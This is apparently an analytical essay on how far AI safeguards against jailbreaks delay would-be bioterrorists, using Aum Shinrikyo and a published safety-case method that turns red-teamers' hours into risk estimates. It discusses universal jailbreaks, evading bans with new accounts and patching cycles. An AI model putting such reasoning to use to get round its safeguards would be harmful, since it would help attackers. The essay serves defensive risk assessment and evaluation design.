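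On these assumptions, bans cut the crowd's chance by about nine tenths but the experts' chance by only a quarter, because the experts usually finish before they are banned. The 20-hour figure is invented, and organised users can come back under new names, so real bans might have less effect. Detection could also lead to a police visit, which might stop an attacker whom a ban would not.

### Friction against less skilled attackers

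Developers argue that safeguards need only make misuse difficult enough for less skilled people who need repeated help. Anthropic comes closest to saying this in describing its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI has warned that models could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that developers justify a release by showing that misuse risk is "tolerably low", which is much easier than showing that nobody can break the safeguards.

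The waiting-time example supports this position if most attackers resemble the crowd. If 100 attackers each spent 200 hours, all of them would get help from an unguarded model, but only about 15 would find a jailbreak for the guarded one. AISI expects novices to take far longer than its experts, and most novices are probably worse at jailbreaking than the people who passed a level of Anthropic's challenge.

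But ten of the 15 who get through are expert jailbreakers, who made up only a tenth of the original group. If these experts are no better than the others at making weapons, the safeguards reduce the risk by 85%. If they are ten times as likely as the others to turn the model's help into a weapon, the reduction is only 45%. An organisation that can recruit good jailbreakers can probably recruit scientists too, so the true reduction might well be closer to 45%.

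The argument for friction is therefore strong for lone novices and much weaker for organised groups. This is consistent with Anthropic's account of its ASL-3 protections, which doesn't claim that they would stop an organisation like Aum. But a novice's difficulties aren't evidence that such an organisation would fail.

### Hours against years

Hours or days of extra work look trivial for a group that plans for years. No prominent published advocate seems to have developed this objection in full, but Aum's history illustrates it. If a dozen people had worked full-time on weapons for two years, they would have put in about 48,000 hours. Seven hours is about 0.015% of that, and even the crowd's 3,700 hours is less than 8%, or about eight weeks' work for the whole team.

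Aum also kept going after repeated failures. Bleek found that the cult tried to correct some of its mistakes and that getting away with earlier crimes encouraged it. Such a group is unlikely to give up its plans if a chatbot blocks it for a week.

One successful break might not be enough, however. Suppose the developer fixes each jailbreak after ten days. A group that needs eight weeks to find each new one would have access less than a fifth of the time, while an expert who needs seven hours could restore access almost immediately. Fixing jailbreaks would therefore hinder a patient but unskilled group much more than a group with a skilled jailbreaker.

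Not every dangerous group is patient, either. Aum lasted for years, but it often dropped technical problems quickly. A cult whose leader changes projects impulsively might abandon a model whose safeguards hold within days and try something else, including a less protected model.

#### What *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) begins its discussion of bioterrorism with Aum and argues that similar groups could achieve "far more devastating results" with AI, because a model could guide them through designing a pathogen, finding materials and spreading it. As evidence, it notes that some leading models without biological safeguards beat experts on many virology tests.

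This argument assumes that lack of knowledge was Aum's main obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues say the cult had "limited expertise", whereas Bleek stresses that it had some relevant expertise and very substantial resources. Both descriptions can be fair, since the head of the biological programme was a trained scientist without practical experience of bacteria. But better advice would not have fixed the cult's leadership, and Bleek thinks several other obstacles would have remained even if the cult had obtained a dangerous agent.

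Hendrycks and colleagues also infer a biological threat from a chemical attack. The subway attack shows that Aum could make and use sarin, but not that the cult was close to a working biological weapon. Its biological record suggests it was far from one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* nevertheless argues that companies should have incentives to detect and prevent malicious use. It lists training models to refuse harmful requests as a well-defined technical problem, and checking customers' identities and coordinating between countries as much harder problems. Its bioterrorism section gives no estimate of how long safeguards would delay a group like Aum. The paper therefore supports the premise that determined groups are dangerous, but it does not support the conclusion that hours of delay are worthless.

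### From an answer to a weapon

Other researchers stress how much work remains after a successful jailbreak. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which a person can write down, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A user who lacks tacit knowledge may be unable to carry out a procedure even if a model explains it well. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reviews studies of state weapons programmes by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel, along with research on would-be bioterrorists. It finds that studies of what these would-be attackers did consistently highlight their difficulties.

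Danzig made a similar point when he presented his team's study of Aum. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". By contrast, he thought people with suitable training could make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

Rosenau (2001) notes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that Aum's program failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. If a project has five obstacles and a 30% chance of getting past each, its overall chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Raising the chance at one obstacle to 90% triples the overall chance, but only to about 0.7%.

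The same arithmetic can also make AI look dangerous. If a model raised the chance of success at each of the five obstacles to 60%, the chance of overcoming all five would rise to about 8%, or 32 times the original. The actual increase depends on whether the model helps at every difficult step or only with planning. In studies by the UK AI Security Institute, novices with a model succeeded at some hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. That weakens the claim that written advice can't make up for a lack of practice, though the heavier users may also have been more motivated.

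Researchers disagree about tacit knowledge too. Some think it matters in all science, not only biology. Lucey's *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (2021) reviews work by Gregory Koblentz and Gary Ackerman, who think new technologies could reduce the need for it. If so, past failures would be a poor guide to future attempts. Bleek, who provides some of the best evidence that bioterrorism is difficult, warns that later groups may be less inept.

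A group also needs more than knowledge. Ackerman's list of requirements, as Lucey reports it, includes technical experts, money, supply networks, secure production sites and a safe haven where the group can work undisturbed. Lucey compared Aum with ISIS and concluded that having more of a safe haven, or being able to change technical approach, makes a chemical weapons effort more likely. A jailbreak might replace part of the expertise and suggest other approaches, but it can't provide a safe haven.

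The argument is much stronger for biological weapons than for chemical ones. Aum pursued both and turned to chemical weapons after its biological ones failed. Strong biological safeguards might push another determined group to do the same. Developers have often applied classifiers to biology first, even though a lack of practical skill is probably a greater obstacle there than in chemistry. That choice is reasonable, because some biological agents are contagious and could kill far more people, but it leaves less protection against chemical weapons, which Aum used successfully.

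### Turning testers' hours into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how to combine these considerations in one estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Davies co-wrote this example with researchers at several institutions, including AISI.

The developer asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that represents a route to large-scale harm. Red-teamers then try to get the guarded model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives. This produces a curve for each red-teamer, which shows how many requests they have gotten the model to fulfill after a given amount of work.

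Testers keep their accounts throughout the main test, because bans would interrupt the search and make the results erratic. The developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use.

The developer then combines the curves and estimates E(r), the time a user needs to get past the safeguards for r requests. If a novice makes Q requests a day with an unguarded model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, with E(r) also measured in days. The method assumes that both novices have the same chance of success once they have the same answers:

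p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Safeguards therefore reduce risk by making people spend longer to reach the same point. Some will give up first. To estimate the yearly damage, the developer multiplies the number of attempts, the damage from each success and the average chance of success:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates the risk with the guarded model and subtracts the risk if no model existed. The remainder is the harm that the model adds. (The published formula for the risk without a model uses the curve for an unguarded one, but the definitions around it suggest that this is a misprint.)

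#### A small example

Suppose people make ten attempts a year, and anyone who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success. The work takes 20 days with an unguarded model, 50 days with a safeguarded one and 100 days without any model. Assume also that 40% of people would last at least 20 days, 10% at least 50 and 2% at least 100, and that nobody who gives up before finishing succeeds.

The expected number of successes a year is 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 with the unguarded model, 0.05 with the guarded one and 0.01 with no model. The safeguards therefore cut the risk the model adds from 0.19 successes a year to 0.04, a fall of 79%.

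If 30% of people, rather than 10%, would keep trying for 50 days, the guarded model would add 0.14 successes a year, 3.5 times as many as before, with the same safeguards and red-team results. A guess about attackers' patience can therefore affect the estimate more than hundreds of hours of careful testing.

Under this method, a group willing to work for three years has the same chance of success with or without the safeguards, but succeeds 30 days later with them. The method assumes that the AI model and its safeguards affect risk only by changing how long the project takes. It includes the days lost to a ban but leaves out the chance that a report to the police ends the project, which may be most of the protection safeguards can offer against a patient group.

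*An Example Safety Case* covers only lone novices who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, not organised groups. It also requires a separate expert judgement that the model can't create serious risk in any other way. Assessing an organisation with Aum's money and staff would require separate estimates of its patience, skill and requests per day. Such an organisation would also be more likely than a novice to succeed without a model, so the model could add more or less harm than it would for a novice.

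#### When the safeguards suddenly fail

The developer also needs to know how quickly it must respond to a new universal jailbreak. In one simulation in *An Example Safety Case*, the risk crossed the chosen limit three months after the safeguards suddenly stopped working. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would have had enough time.

The three-month figure depends on invented settings and on the assumption that attackers need a long time to use the model. A group with only one step left might need access for just a day. *An Example Safety Case* acknowledges that its approach works poorly for harms that take only a few requests, because the developer probably couldn't respond in time.

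### Which inputs are guesses

Red-team tests directly measure only one of the method's main inputs, the time needed to get past the safeguards, and experts still have to adjust that measurement. Two other inputs rely partly on tests of the model's abilities, and the rest are expert judgements.

| Input | Where it comes from now | What could replace the guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get past the safeguards | Red-team tests, adjusted for bans | Timed tests of novices and small groups under normal enforcement |
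| Requests a day with an unguarded model | Ability tests and expert judgement | Records of how novices use a model during long practical tasks |
| Chance of success with an unguarded model | Ability tests and expert judgement | Controlled trials of harmless laboratory tasks |
| Chance of success without a model | Expert judgement | The same trials without a model, plus historical cases |
| Number of attempts and attackers' patience | Expert judgement | Developers' misuse reports, combined with police and intelligence records |
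| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement | No direct test is possible |

*An Example Safety Case* calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can choose a cautious value for each parameter, but multiplying several cautious values may greatly exaggerate the risk. The paper warns that such estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. A developer should therefore publish a range for each parameter and show which parameters change the conclusion.

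Controlled trials could show how much a model improves novices' chances at each practical step, but they don't measure how long the same people would take to break its safeguards. Misuse reports could help estimate how many people try and how long they persist, if developers separated serious biological and chemical attempts from other violations.

Almost all published times come from people with some skill at jailbreaking, so timed tests with novices would fill the most obvious gap. A developer could run these tests without dangerous questions by setting a copy of its classifiers to block a harmless but difficult subject, then asking people without training to complete a project in it. Participants would use ordinary accounts, face normal bans, and have no grader to tell them which answers were right.

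Such a test could be informative even if every novice failed. If none of 60 novices found a universal jailbreak in 50 hours each, the result would suggest, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 5% of similar people could do so in that time. It would be weak evidence about a group with an expert, so the developer should also test small teams, which could include a scientist, an experienced jailbreaker, or both. Comparing the teams' times and the accuracy of their answers would show which kind of skill helps a group more.
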